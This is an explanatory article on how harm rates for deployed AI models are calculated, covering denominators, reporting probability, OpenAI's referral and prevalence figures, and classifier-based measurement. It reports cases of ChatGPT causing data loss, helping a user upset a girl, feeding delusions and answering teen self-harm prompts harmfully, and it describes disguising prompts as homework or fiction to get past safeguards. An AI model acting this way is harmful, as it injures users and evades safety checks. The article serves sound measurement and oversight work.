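# Harm rates for deployed AI models: how they are calculated and why the denominator matters

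## What a harm rate is and why counts alone mislead

The harm rate of a deployed AI model is the number of harmful events (the numerator) divided by the amount of use in which they could have occurred (the denominator). Drug regulators and road-safety agencies have used rates like this for decades. AI companies and the bodies that oversee them are newer to them, and mostly have counts of incident reports, user complaints, and conversations that a company's own systems have flagged as abuse. To judge from these counts whether a model is safe, or safer than the one before it, they also need to know how much each model was used and what share of the harms was recorded.

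OpenAI published a typical bare count on October 30, 2026. It said it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September, meaning reports to police or other authorities about possible violence it had spotted on ChatGPT. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) notes that OpenAI did not give the number of users or conversations, a total for any earlier quarter, a list of countries, or the number of referrals that ended in an arrest or a charge. The first of OpenAI's promised half-yearly safety reports is not due until early 2027, according to *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT’s limits on weapons and past mass attacks* (Constantin, 2026).

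The count of 200 referrals in the quarter is almost no help in judging whether ChatGPT became more dangerous over the summer. There is no earlier quarter to compare it with, and even if referrals had risen, growth in the number of users might account for all of the increase. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote in a letter to Canada's AI minister that hundreds of millions of people use the company's products. If the true figure were 500 million, 200 referrals would come to one for every 2.5 million users in the quarter. The rate could be that low because threats are rare or because OpenAI passes on few of the threats it should. It also isn't a harm rate, because a referral means only that OpenAI judged a user might hurt somebody, whether or not ChatGPT did anything to help.

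### The parts of a rate

Exposure is the opportunity for a harm to occur. Nobody can count opportunities directly, so harm rates use a countable proxy as the denominator, such as messages, conversations or users. These proxies are rough. A conversation about spreadsheet formulas counts as much as any other conversation, even though it gives a chatbot almost no opportunity to encourage an attack.

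Prevalence is the share of messages, conversations or users that show a given feature in a given period, such as the share of one month's conversations in which the user talks about wanting to hurt someone. The feature need not be a harm, so a prevalence is not always a harm rate, though people often read it as one. The prevalence of violent talk, for example, mostly reflects users' behavior.

The last part is the reporting probability, the chance that a harm which occurred is reported and recorded. Together these give an identity on which most of the later arguments about harm rates depend:

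**reports = exposure × harm rate × reporting probability**

Exposure times harm rate is the number of harms that happened. Multiplying by the reporting probability leaves the ones that reached somebody's records. (Real systems also collect false reports, which come on top; the identity sets them aside.)

Suppose people hold 100 million conversations with a model in a year, one conversation in every 100,000 leads to a harm, and 5% of harms get reported. That makes 1,000 harms and 50 reports. The next year the company receives 200 reports. Every row after the first in this table of invented figures is consistent with those 200 reports.

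| What changed | Conversations | Harms per 100,000 conversations | Reporting probability | Harms | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 100 million | 1 | 5% | 1,000 | 50 |
| Four times the use | 400 million | 1 | 5% | 4,000 | 200 |
| Four times the harm rate | 100 million | 4 | 5% | 4,000 | 200 |
| Four times the reporting | 100 million | 1 | 20% | 1,000 | 200 |
| Eight times the use, half the harm rate | 800 million | 0.5 | 5% | 4,000 | 200 |

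If use has quadrupled, the model is as safe per conversation as before, but four times as many harms occur, and a regulator may well care about that. If the harm rate has quadrupled, something has gone wrong with the model or with the way people use it. If reporting has quadrupled, the number of harms hasn't changed and people are reporting more of them. In the bottom row, reports have quadrupled even though the harm rate has halved.

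A company can resolve part of this from its own logs, since it knows how many conversations it served. Dividing the first year's 50 reports by 100 million conversations gives one report per two million conversations. That figure is the harm rate multiplied by the reporting probability, and the company cannot separate the two without an outside estimate of one of them. In the example, the reporting probability is 5%, so the true harm rate is twenty times higher. If the reporting probability is 5% in both years, it cancels when one year's figure is divided by the other's. A company can therefore sometimes show that a model has improved without knowing how harmful it is, provided the reporting probability has not changed.

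### A reporting probability that moved

For OpenAI's referrals, there is good reason to think it did not. The event to count is a credible threat in a conversation, and the reporting probability is the chance that OpenAI notices the threat and passes it to the police. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes the process. Automated systems analyse what users write and how they behave, and flag possible violations. Trained staff read each flagged case in context and may dismiss it, ban the account or send it for closer review. A limited subset gets a deeper investigation using structured criteria, and OpenAI notifies the police when it finds an imminent and credible risk of harm to others. OpenAI handles most enforcement, including bans for violence, internally. The 200 referrals are the cases that passed through all these steps, so a change at any step would change the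 count.

OpenAI did change one step, its criteria for referring users to the police. In June 2025 it banned the ChatGPT account of a person who killed eight people in a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, more than seven months later. Global News reported that the company told the police about the account only after the attack, because it had seen no "credible or imminent planning" at the time of the ban. In a letter of February 2026, O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had since loosened its criteria, so that a user no longer has to discuss a target, a means and a time before the company makes a referral. She wrote that OpenAI would refer the banned account under the new criteria. The same messages would therefore add one to the count of referrals now, although they would have added nothing in June 2025.

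O'Leary also disclosed that OpenAI's system for catching repeat offenders had missed a second account the attacker opened. The company discovered the account after the attacker's name became public.

The count can also change for other reasons while users' behavior stays the same. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said that OpenAI would review previously flagged cases and refer any that met the new standard, though the company did not confirm this to BetaKit (*OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting*). If it did so, old conversations would be counted as new referrals. More reviewers would probably also mean more referrals. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* says a small team reviews the conversations of users who seem to be planning to harm others, and Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny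 group that cannot keep up with the material. Decisions higher up in the company may also have reduced the count. Bond (2026), in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, reported on lawsuits alleging that OpenAI's global affairs team overruled recommendations to alert police about the Tumbler Ridge suspect, which OpenAI denies.

### Four events that go by the name of harm

The invented example treated a harm as one definite thing. In practice people use the word for at least four:

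- a risky user message, such as a plan to kill a relative;
- a bad model response, such as help with that plan;
- an effect on the user, who may end the conversation more distressed, more deluded or more set on the plan;
- an injury or loss, such as a death, stolen money or deleted data.

Risky user messages and bad model responses often occur separately. Rijo found the case of a 36-year-old farmer in Brazil among the news stories OpenAI linked in support of its referrals. The authorities accuse him of telling ChatGPT, in conversations over two months, that he meant to murder his eight-year-old son and attack the police. OpenAI passed the information to the FBI, and from there it reached Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The man denies guilt through his lawyer, who also argues that OpenAI handed over only his client's messages, not ChatGPT's replies. If the lawyer is right, investigators have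 a record of risky user messages but no way to tell whether the model responded badly.

The reverse also happens: a request with nothing risky in it can get a bad response that leads to real loss. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes a user who asked ChatGPT for a spreadsheet macro to delete selected data, in words that could have meant certain cells or whole rows. ChatGPT wrote code that deleted whole rows, without asking which the user meant or allowing for a backup. The user ran it and reported losing everything. Another of Sheahan's cases shows that the third event can leave out the person most at risk. A user wanted to make a girl cry, and ChatGPT supplied increasingly pointed tactics. The conversation shows the user growing anxious, but the girl does not appear in it.

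Anyone reporting a rate therefore needs to state which event the numerator counts. When OpenAI tested a feature that gives its GPT-5.5 Instant model short safety summaries as context, it reported that safe responses improved by 52% in cases of possible harm to others and by 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm. Those figures measure how the model behaves in conversations that are already risky. If such conversations became ten times as common, the figures would stay the same but the number of bad responses would rise tenfold.

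### Who generates the counts

Incident reports come mostly from outside the company, from journalists, lawyers and researchers who write after something has visibly gone wrong. Public archives such as the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor collect these reports. Most describe injuries and losses, because those make news. The conversation behind an injury is available only if someone publishes it or it comes out in a court case. An entry in the AI Incident Database, another public archive, reproduces O'Leary's letter, so its information about OpenAI's handling of the account is limited to what OpenAI chose to tell a minister. The archives leave out harms that nobody traces to a chatbot, as well as most near misses.

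User complaints can cover a bad response that the user noticed, an effect that the user felt, and sometimes a loss, as with the deleted spreadsheet. Their main weakness is that they miss failures the user cannot recognise. Sheahan had AI models read ChatGPT conversations in which the user's mood got worse and judge whether ChatGPT had done something to cause it. Such conversations were about twice as likely as others to contain violations of the Model Spec, OpenAI's rules for how its models should behave, and some of the failures appeared to be imperceptible to people. But this method still depends on the user's mood getting worse. A person whom a chatbot has flattered into a delusion may be delighted with it, and so would neither complain nor show a drop in mood.

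Abuse detections come from the company's own automated systems and reviewers. They are strongest on risky user messages, because the systems mainly scan those, although a company can use the same kind of tool on its model's responses, as Sheahan did. The company cannot see what a user does after closing the app unless the police or the press report it. A detection system also finds only what someone has set it to look for. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a reprint of a New York Times investigation, reports that OpenAI's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material while ChatGPT was drawing some users into delusions. They were not yet searching for signs of self-harm or psychological distress, so their count of such conversations would have been zero. The MIT Media Lab's copy of the article adds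 that executives were already getting emails from users about strange, revelatory exchanges, so the complaints arrived before the detections.

Adding the three sources into one total would be a mistake. One death could be counted three times, through a news story, a complaint from the family and a flagged account, while thousands of bad responses were not counted at all.

### Santoro's denominator problem

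*The Denominator Problem in AI Governance* (Santoro, 2026) gave the difficulty its current name. Michael Santoro, a professor of management at Santa Clara University, encountered the problem while advising a project to sort types of AI incident by phase, from rare through rapidly spreading to endemic. Sorting them requires estimates of how fast harms occur and how widely systems are used. The OECD's monitor lists thousands of documented harms. Santoro argues that if the reported number doubles in a year, the systems may be failing more often, reporting or detection may have improved, or deployment may have doubled, and the data are not enough to distinguish these explanations.

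He regards self-driving cars as the exception, because regulators can calculate their crashes per mile. Elsewhere the denominator is hard to find. For example, nearly all of the largest American companies use software to track job applicants, but that is a count of companies. Calculating a rate of discrimination would require the number of hiring decisions that AI shaped, which no one collects.

His hardest case is medicine, for which he identifies three possible denominators. The most fine-grained is the model inference, which is any output an AI system generates, whether or not a clinician looks at it. A single hospital stay can produce hundreds of inferences, and current hospital records cannot link any one of them to what later happened to the patient. The second is the AI-assisted clinical decision, in which the system makes a recommendation and a clinician responds. Hospitals could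 count these decisions if their records marked them, but most do not. The third is the patient encounter, which includes any encounter in which an AI system is active. It is the easiest to approximate but also the coarsest, because it counts a trivial use of AI the same as one that decided the treatment.

The choice of denominator can change the rate greatly. Suppose a hypothetical hospital has 10 adverse outcomes in 10,000 encounters, and those encounters involved 30,000 AI-assisted decisions and 2 million inferences. The rate is one per 1,000 encounters, one per 3,000 decisions or one per 200,000 inferences. Santoro adds that each denominator implies a different view of who is responsible. He also wants any denominator broken down by race, gender, insurance status and clinical pathway, since an average can hide a group that fares much worse. He cautions that even a perfectly measured rate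 of adverse outcomes per AI-assisted decision would not establish that the AI caused them, which requires a comparison with care given without it.

Santoro calls a numerator without a denominator "uninterpretable", which is about right for judging a trend. But a denominator would settle less than he suggests. If reports double, knowing the exposure shows whether growth in use explains the increase. It does not show whether systems got worse or reporting got better, because the identity still multiplies the harm rate by the reporting probability. Unlike Santoro's hospital, OpenAI does not have to wait for anyone to build a registry, because ChatGPT conversations run on its own service. The 200 referrals still lack a published figure for use, and a decision about which figure that should be.

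## Choosing what to divide by: tokens, messages, conversations or users

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated how often signs of serious distress appear on ChatGPT, both as a share of users active in a given week and as a share of the messages they send. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) puts possible signs of psychosis or mania at 0.07% of users and 0.01% of messages, so the rate per user is seven times the rate per message for the same traffic.

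| Sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |
| Explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | not given |
| Explicit or implicit indicators of suicidal ideation or intent | not given | 0.05% |

All of these are prevalences. They concern the state of the user, and ChatGPT may have responded well or badly.

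### Getting from users to messages

The link between the two columns is the number of messages a user sends. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, put ChatGPT's traffic at 18 billion messages a week in July 2025. By October more than 800 million people were using it every week, according to the technology newsletter Platformer. For psychosis and mania the arithmetic goes like this:

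- 18 billion messages ÷ 800 million users = about 22 messages per user per week.
- 0.07% of 800 million users = 560,000 users showing signs.
- 0.01% of 18 billion messages = 1.8 million messages showing signs.
- 1.8 million ÷ 560,000 = about three such messages per user showing signs.

The same steps for emotional attachment give 5.4 million messages from 1.2 million users, or between four and five each. A user with signs of psychosis or mania sends about three messages a week that show them. If that person sends 22 messages a week, like the average user, the other 19 or so are about something else. The share of users is much higher than the share of messages because one message with these signs is enough to add the person to the count of users, while all 22 go into the denominator for messages.

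"About three" is a rough estimate. OpenAI's 0.01% is rounded, so the true share could be anywhere from 0.005% to 0.015%, or between 1.6 and 4.8 messages per user who showed signs. The 18 billion messages also date from July, when ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users. Using both July figures gives an average of 26 messages per user, and nearly four messages showing signs for each user who showed them. OpenAI does not state whether its "messages" include ChatGPT's replies. All the percentages also depend on automated classifiers, which make mistakes.

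The two suicide figures can't be meaningfully divided this way because they use different definitions. The 0.15% covers only users with explicit signs of planning or intent, while the 0.05% also includes messages that merely hint at suicidal thoughts. Dividing 9 million messages by 1.2 million users gives 7.5 each, but many of those messages may come from people who show no explicit signs and so are not among the 1.2 million. The real number of explicit messages per user could be seven or one. OpenAI would have to publish both shares under the same definition to settle it.

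News reports confused the definitions almost at once. Health Tech World's *ChatGPT discloses data on users exhibiting suicidal ideation or psychosis symptoms* (2025) included suicidal thoughts in the 0.07%, which covers only psychosis and mania. The news site DIGIT gave the 0.05%, which is a share of messages, as a share of conversations. If the average conversation had six messages, and a conversation with suicidal content had two messages that showed it, 0.05% of messages would be 0.15% of conversations, three times the figure DIGIT gave.

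Adding up the rows is also a mistake, since some users show more than one kind of sign, as OpenAI notes. The three user shares sum to 0.37%, or about 3 million people. If the groups overlapped as much as possible, the total would be 0.15%, or 1.2 million.

### Tokens, messages and conversations

A token is the chunk of text in which a language model reads and writes, roughly three-quarters of an English word. AI companies count tokens to bill customers and plan computing capacity, so they already have the number. A rate per token measures how much harm comes with a given volume of text, which few people outside the company need to know. A company can also easily lower the rate by accident. If a new model uses ten times as many tokens to give the same answers, because its hidden reasoning is longer, its harm rate per token drops by 90%. Dividing by tokens also makes a company look safer if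 its models mostly write long stretches of code.

Dividing by messages makes more sense when a single reply can do the damage, as with instructions for making a poison, but it works badly for harms that build up. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes safety updates for risk that emerges over time through subtle or changing cues. A person sliding into a delusion over 300 messages may never send one that looks alarming alone. Even ordinary messages can be meaningless without context. Chatterji and colleagues give the example of a user who writes only "10 more" after asking for cultural activities to do with teenagers. For this reason, they also showed their classifier the ten previous messages.

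A rate per message also falls when people chat more, even if the company has done nothing to improve safety. Total ChatGPT messages grew more than fivefold in the year to July 2025, and Chatterji and colleagues found that use per person had grown among users from every sign-up period. If users start asking ChatGPT for recipes and send twice as many messages as a result, but their chance of a crisis in any week stays the same, the share of messages showing a crisis halves while the share of users showing one is unchanged.

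Conversations seem the natural unit for advice, since a person usually starts one with some purpose. The trouble is that one conversation may be a single question and another may run for weeks. If a model had a 1% chance of responding badly at each turn, and each turn were independent of the last, then 1% of one-turn conversations would contain a bad response, but 39% of fifty-turn conversations would. A trend towards longer conversations would push up the rate per conversation even if the model were no worse at any given turn. (The independence is generous, because a model that has gone along with a delusion at turn ten is probably likelier to do so at turn eleven.)

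The rate per conversation also depends on the app's design. An app that keeps everything in one continuous thread produces fewer, longer conversations than one where people open a new chat for every question. A company could lower its rate per conversation just by encouraging users to start new chats more often.

### Users, weeks and years

Public-health officials would mostly want a rate per user, because they care how many people a harm reaches. A per-user rate counts a person who asks one question a week the same as one who uses the chatbot every night, whereas a per-message rate gives the second person far more weight. Chatterji and colleagues faced this choice and drew two samples from about 130,000 users. In one, people counted in proportion to the messages they sent. The other included at most six messages from each person.

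A count of users is actually a count of accounts, or of browser cookies for people who have not logged in, so someone with two email addresses or two devices can appear twice. Duplicates enlarge the denominator and usually make the rate look lower, although a dangerous user with two accounts, like the Tumbler Ridge attacker, can also enter the numerator twice. A surge of casual newcomers lowers the rate too, while heavier use raises it because each extra message is another chance for a user to be counted in the numerator.

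The share of users is the easiest of these figures to convert into a number of people, which makes it useful to critics. OpenAI called conversations about psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking "extremely rare". Platformer calculated that the percentages meant 560,000 people with signs of psychosis or mania and 1.2 million with signs of suicidal plans, and called those numbers disturbingly large. Both descriptions are fair. OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing the share of users, since the share of messages would have looked much better.

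The numbers of people are now out of date. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) gave a new total of more than 900 million weekly users but no new prevalence figures. By September the company was claiming over 1 billion, according to Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*. If the 0.07% estimate still held, at least 700,000 people a week would show signs of psychosis or mania. But that estimate covered one period in 2025, and OpenAI warned at the time that its estimates might change materially.

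It is tempting to turn the weekly share into a yearly one, and the published figures do not allow it. The number of people who show signs at some point in a year is:

**people in a year = 52 × people in an average week ÷ average number of weeks in which each person shows signs**

OpenAI has not published the last term. If the same 560,000 people show signs of psychosis or mania every week, the yearly total is also 560,000. If each person shows signs in only one week, the total is 29 million, and if each does so in four weeks, it is 7.3 million. Expressing any of these totals as a share of users would also require the number of different people who used ChatGPT during the year, which must exceed the number in any one week. OpenAI could estimate this fairly well from its account records, but nobody outside the company can.

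User-years avoid part of this difficulty because calculating them doesn't require knowing which users came back. One user-year is one person using a product for a year, or two people using it for six months each. Epidemiologists divide by person-years when people enter and leave a study at different times, and the method suits harms that happen at a definite moment, such as a death. A service that keeps 800 million active users for twelve months accumulates about 800 million user-years, so 80 deaths (an invented number) would be a rate of one per 10 million user-years.

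A user-year doesn't reflect how a person used the product. Someone who looks up recipes for a year and someone who confides in the model every night for a year each count as one user-year, so the measure favours a company with a vast number of light users. It also counts a user's first month the same as any later month. If delusions take six months of daily use to develop, a product that has just gained 100 million new users will show a temporarily low rate.

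### Actions and tasks

Harm rates for agents, which are AI models that carry out a job through a series of actions such as editing files, running code or sending emails, can be calculated per task or per action. Suppose an agent performs 1,000 tasks, each taking 200 actions, and deletes the wrong files in two of them. That is one accident per 500 tasks, or one per 100,000 actions. Its developer then releases a version that checks its work more often and takes 400 actions per task, but still has two accidents in 1,000 tasks. The rate per action has halved to one per 200,000, although customers lose files as often as before.

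Customers would therefore do better to ask for the rate per task. That rate also drifts, but in the other direction, as people give agents bigger jobs. A day-long task offers many more chances to delete something than a ten-minute one, so accidents per task can rise even as accidents per hour fall. Reporting the rate separately for tasks of different lengths would help. It might be better still to count only actions that are hard to undo, such as deletions, payments and messages to strangers, because reading a file a thousand times adds a thousand actions but hardly any opportunity for harm.

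### How harmless use dilutes a rate

The same thing happens to chatbots on a larger scale when the mix of uses changes. Suppose people have 10 million personal-advice conversations with a model each month, and 1,000 of them lead to harm. People also have coding conversations with it, which harm no one, and over a year these grow from 10 million to 90 million a month.

| | Personal advice | Coding | Harms | Overall harm rate | Harm rate in personal advice |
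|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 10 million | 10 million | 1,000 | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| After | 10 million | 90 million | 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

The overall rate has fallen fivefold, although the model is no safer for anyone. If the model had become twice as dangerous to people seeking advice, causing 2,000 harms instead of 1,000, the overall rate would still have fallen from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50,000. A company that divides its harms by its total traffic each year will report this kind of improvement without any intent to mislead, as long as its coding traffic grows faster than the rest.

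In ChatGPT, the mix has moved the other way, toward use unrelated to work. Chatterji and colleagues estimated that non-work messages rose from 238 million a day in June 2024 to 1,911 million a year later, while work messages rose from 213 million to 716 million, which raised the non-work share from 53% to 73%. Technical help, which includes programming, fell from 12% of use to about 5%, possibly because programmers had moved to coding agents and to the API, the interface through which other software calls OpenAI's models. Most of the shift came from existing users changing their habits, so following a fixed group of users would not have removed it.

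If personal conversations carry more risk than work conversations, ChatGPT's overall harm rate probably rose that year even if the models' behaviour didn't change. The rate across all of OpenAI's models, including the coding traffic that had moved out of ChatGPT, may well have fallen. A company with both chat and coding products can choose which rate to publish.

Outsiders also have no standard mix of uses with which to correct for this. In the June 2025 figures, 27% of ChatGPT messages were for work. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) found 61.1% in a sample of Australian conversations, against 37.3% in a global comparison from OpenAI Signals. The Australian conversations come from WildChat, a public collection from people who used a third-party chatbot and agreed to share what they wrote, so the gap may reflect who volunteers as much as how Australians use ChatGPT. *How People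 Use ChatGPT* (2026), a different study with the same main title, covers four other countries. Personal use ranged from 55% of conversations in Nigeria to 64% in Brazil. Work made up only 18.5% in India, where the sample was young and included many students. In Brazil, work and non-work use were almost equal in early 2023, but non-work use later settled at around 80%. A harm rate measured on any one of these groups could be badly wrong for another.

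The remedy is to publish separate rates by type of use, age group and intensity of use. In the invented example, the rate for personal advice would then correctly stay at 1 in 10,000 throughout. Anthropic has published some rates by topic. OpenAI's own numbers illustrate how much a narrower denominator changes a rate. Chatterji and colleagues found that relationships and personal reflection accounted for 1.9% of ChatGPT messages. If all the messages showing emotional attachment fell under that heading (some surely don't), they would make up about 1 in 60 messages there, compared with 1 in 3,300 overall.

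A per-user rate can also hide differences between heavy and light users. Imagine 1 million heavy users who suffer 100 harms a year and 99 million light users who suffer 99. The overall rate is about 2 per million users, but heavy users face 100 per million and light users face 1. If another 100 million light users signed up and were harmed at the same rate as existing light users, the overall rate would fall to about 1.5 per million, while the rate for heavy users would stay at 100.

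Harm rates by age are harder to calculate, at least with existing data. The sample that Chatterji and colleagues classified excluded users who gave their age as under 18, people who had refused to let OpenAI train on their messages, people who had not logged in, deleted conversations, and banned accounts. Some of these exclusions had good privacy reasons. But they mean the study provides no denominator for children or banned users, two of the groups for whom a harm rate matters most.

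Finer divisions also make each group's rate vary more by chance, because each group contains fewer harms. And a company with thirty rates can advertise only the best three. To prevent this, it would have to fix the groups before seeing the results and then publish the rates for all of them.

### Dividing by risky conversations only

Carried far enough, this narrowing leaves only the conversations in which something could go wrong. The share of those in which the model responds badly is the conditional failure rate. It answers the question a worried parent would ask: if my child tells this thing about wanting to die, what happens? Coding traffic cannot dilute it, and neither can a flood of new users asking for recipes. It is one of two factors in the rate of bad responses:

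**bad responses per conversation = prevalence of risky conversations × conditional failure rate**

If 1 conversation in 1,000 is risky and the model responds badly in 2% of those, it responds badly in 1 conversation in 50,000. This multiplication is valid only if the 2% was measured on the same ordinary risky conversations that were counted to get the 1 in 1,000, and hardly any published conditional failure rates are measured that way.

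OpenAI published test results for three areas in October 2025, alongside its prevalence figures. It ran its new version of GPT-5 and the August version through more than 1,000 difficult conversations in each area, and automated graders checked whether the replies complied with the company's rules. On self-harm and suicide, the new version complied in 91% of cases and failed in 9%. The table shows all the results as failure rates and compares the improvement in each area with OpenAI's estimate of the improvement in real conversations with the released model.

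| Area | Failed the hard test, August version | Failed the hard test, October version | Fall in the hard test | Estimated fall in production traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 73% | 8% | 89% | 65% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 23% | 9% | 61% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance | 50% | 3% | 94% | about 80% |

The 9% failure rate can't be used to estimate how many of the 9 million weekly messages with signs of suicidal thoughts get a bad response. OpenAI chose the test conversations because they were likely to make its models fail, to leave room to measure progress, and it warns that the error rates "are not representative of average production traffic". Multiplying the two figures would give 810,000 bad responses a week, but if the true failure rate on ordinary risky messages were 1%, there would be 90,000, and at 0.1% there would be 9,000. The last two columns also show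 that a hard test doesn't reliably measure proportional improvement. It greatly overstated the gain for psychosis and emotional reliance but came close for suicide.

A failure in this test means that a reply did not fully comply with OpenAI's own description of good behaviour, not that someone was injured. People can disagree about whether a reply complies. When OpenAI had clinicians rate responses, they agreed with one another in 71–77% of cases.

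The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group now called the Center for Countering Digital Harm, has produced much worse numbers for the same product. For its November 2026 report *Safety Not Found*, researchers set up four ChatGPT accounts in Britain, Ireland, the United States and Canada, using birth dates that made the users 13. According to Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT Generated a Zero-Calorie Meal Plan* (2026), they sent 120 prompts about suicide and self-harm, eating disorders and illegal drugs, and judged 41% of the responses harmful. They counted a response as harmful if it gave information that could enable the behaviour, encouraged it or made it seem normal, even if it included a warning or a crisis line. The meal plan for a day of zero calories therefore counted, although ChatGPT had added a disclaimer.

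The researchers then disguised the prompts that had received safe answers, for instance as homework or fiction, and tried them again. This brought the harmful share to 82%. In a post that Tech Times UK reproduces, the group described this as ChatGPT giving harmful advice "82% of the time with simple bypasses", which isn't quite what the procedure measured. About 49 of the 120 prompts had drawn harmful answers on the first attempt, without a bypass. The disguises then worked on roughly 49 of the remaining 71, or about 70%. Because the researchers retried only the prompts that had received safe answers, the total could not fall. Some of those prompts might have drawn harmful answers on a second attempt even without a disguise, because a chatbot can respond differently to the same words.

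The first figure, 41%, comes from 120 prompts about dangerous subjects, all written by researchers. Nobody has published how often real 13-year-olds send anything like them, so the figure is not a rate for ordinary use by children. Nor is it clearly a rate for children in distress, who may write more vaguely, or at much greater length, than a researcher would. This hardly matters for the group's own argument. Newsroom America's *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (2026) carries the group's statement that the stakes are "too high for safeguards to fail even once". One goodbye letter written for a simulated 13-year-old is enough to show that such a failure can happen, but a different kind of sample would be needed to show how often it does.

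The choice of prompts can change which of two models looks safer. In an earlier test by the same group, reported by Futurism, GPT-5 gave harmful responses to 63 of 120 prompts and the older GPT-4o to 52. But on OpenAI's set of hard self-harm conversations, its clinicians found that the new GPT-5 gave 52% fewer undesired answers than GPT-4o. OpenAI replied that the group had tested GPT-5 before an update in early October, which may fully explain the difference. However, the two tests also used different prompts and different criteria for a bad answer, and either could produce a gap of that size.

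Collecting more responses to the same prompts doesn't fix this. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Is ChatGPT a real or fake friend?* reports that 53% of 1,200 responses were harmful, but those responses came from running 60 prompts 20 times each. That gives a good estimate of how ChatGPT handles those 60 prompts, which are still a small sample of the millions of things a troubled teenager might type.

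The rate of parental alerts in the November test also depends on the denominator. The researchers linked each child's account to a parent's account to see whether ChatGPT would alert the parent. The Irish parent received two alerts, the British parent one and the others none. ChatGPT therefore alerted half of the parents, but sent alerts for 2.5% of the 120 original prompts. The group's statement used the rate per prompt, saying that ChatGPT had failed to notify parents "in almost all cases".

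A larger test suggests why new accounts may mislead. The Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the American non-profit Common Sense Media, tried more than 4,000 prompts before and after OpenAI launched a mode for teenagers in August 2026. Its testers received no alerts from more than a dozen new accounts on which they had explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating, but did receive some from accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations. If alerts depend on an account's history, as the institute suspects, a test on new accounts will understate how often parents of long-standing users receive them, though it would still be accurate for a child who signs up during a crisis.

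The institute also sensibly narrowed its denominator to cases in which ChatGPT ought to have referred the user to crisis support, and found that it failed to do so in more than one in four. For five especially severe harms, the institute set a pass mark of 95%, and ChatGPT fell below it on three. The institute sent the same prompts on the same kinds of accounts before and after the launch, so it could also tell that some protections had got worse. This comparison is valid even if the prompts aren't typical of teenagers, as long as they stay the same.

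To measure the actual rate of bad responses, someone has to judge the replies in a random sample of real risky conversations. OpenAI appears to have done something close to this, since estimating a 65% fall in bad responses to suicidal users in production traffic requires some estimate of the rate before and after. It published only the fall, which would be 65% whether the rate had gone from 10% to 3.5% or from 1% to 0.35%.

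## Measuring harmful events with automated classifiers

Judging a random sample of real conversations is slow work when the harm is rare. If 1 conversation in 10,000 is harmful, someone who spends a minute on each will read for about four working weeks to find one. AI companies therefore leave most of the reading to classifiers, automated detectors that label conversations as harmful or not and are often language models themselves. A careful measurement has six steps:

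1. Define the harm in writing, with examples that fall just inside and just outside the definition.
2. Draw a random sample of production traffic, meaning real conversations between users and a released model.
3. Run the classifier on the sample and note the share it flags.
4. Have people label some of the same traffic, to estimate how often the classifier is wrong.
5. Correct the flagged share for those mistakes.
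6. Publish the result as a range that allows for luck in the sample and for uncertainty about the classifier.

According to *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), evaluators commonly stop at step 3 when they use language models to grade other models' answers.

### Sampling views on social platforms

Social platforms have sampled their traffic for years, using people to label the samples. Facebook (2019) compared this to measuring pollutants in the air, because what matters is the share of the content people take in that is harmful. Since 2017, YouTube has tracked its violative view rate, the share of video views that go to videos breaking its rules. Google's *Transparency Report* says that reviewers judge the videos from a sample of views, leaving out spam. When YouTube (2021) first published the rate, it was 0.16–0.18%, down more than 70% from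 2017.

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, also divides by views, because a post that nobody sees does little damage. According to Meta's *Prevalence* (2025), two people may label the same sampled view, and a third settles any disagreement. Meta samples more heavily where violations are more likely, and for the rarest violations it can estimate only an upper limit. If every view had the same chance of selection, Meta would need to sample about 1.2 million views to place a prevalence between 0.07% and 0.08% with 95% confidence.

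The latest figures come from Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026):

| Platform | Violation | Share of views, Q4 2025 | Share of views, Q2 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | Adult nudity and sexual activity | 0.10–0.11% | 0.07–0.08% |
| Facebook | Violent and graphic content | 0.15–0.16% | 0.20–0.21% |
| Instagram | Violent and graphic content | 0.09–0.10% | 0.14–0.15% |

Meta attributes the fall in nudity to language models that closed gaps in its enforcement, and the rise in violent content to real-world events. The labeller may also have changed between the two columns, which could also explain the fall. In March, Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) announced that the company had begun using AI to help measure prevalence and that its next reports would reflect this.

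A change in the labeller or the rules can change the measured harm rate. In the fourth quarter of 2025, the prevalence of nudity on Instagram appeared to rise from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%, which Meta attributed to better training for the reviewers who label the samples. Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes* records that stricter rules on gambling videos in early 2025 slightly raised the violative view rate.

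Meta leaves private conversations on Messenger and Instagram Direct out of its measurement. Nearly everything people write to a chatbot is private in the same way, so an AI company that copied Meta's method would need staff to read hundreds of thousands of personal conversations. Privacy is therefore a second reason, besides cost, to use classifiers.

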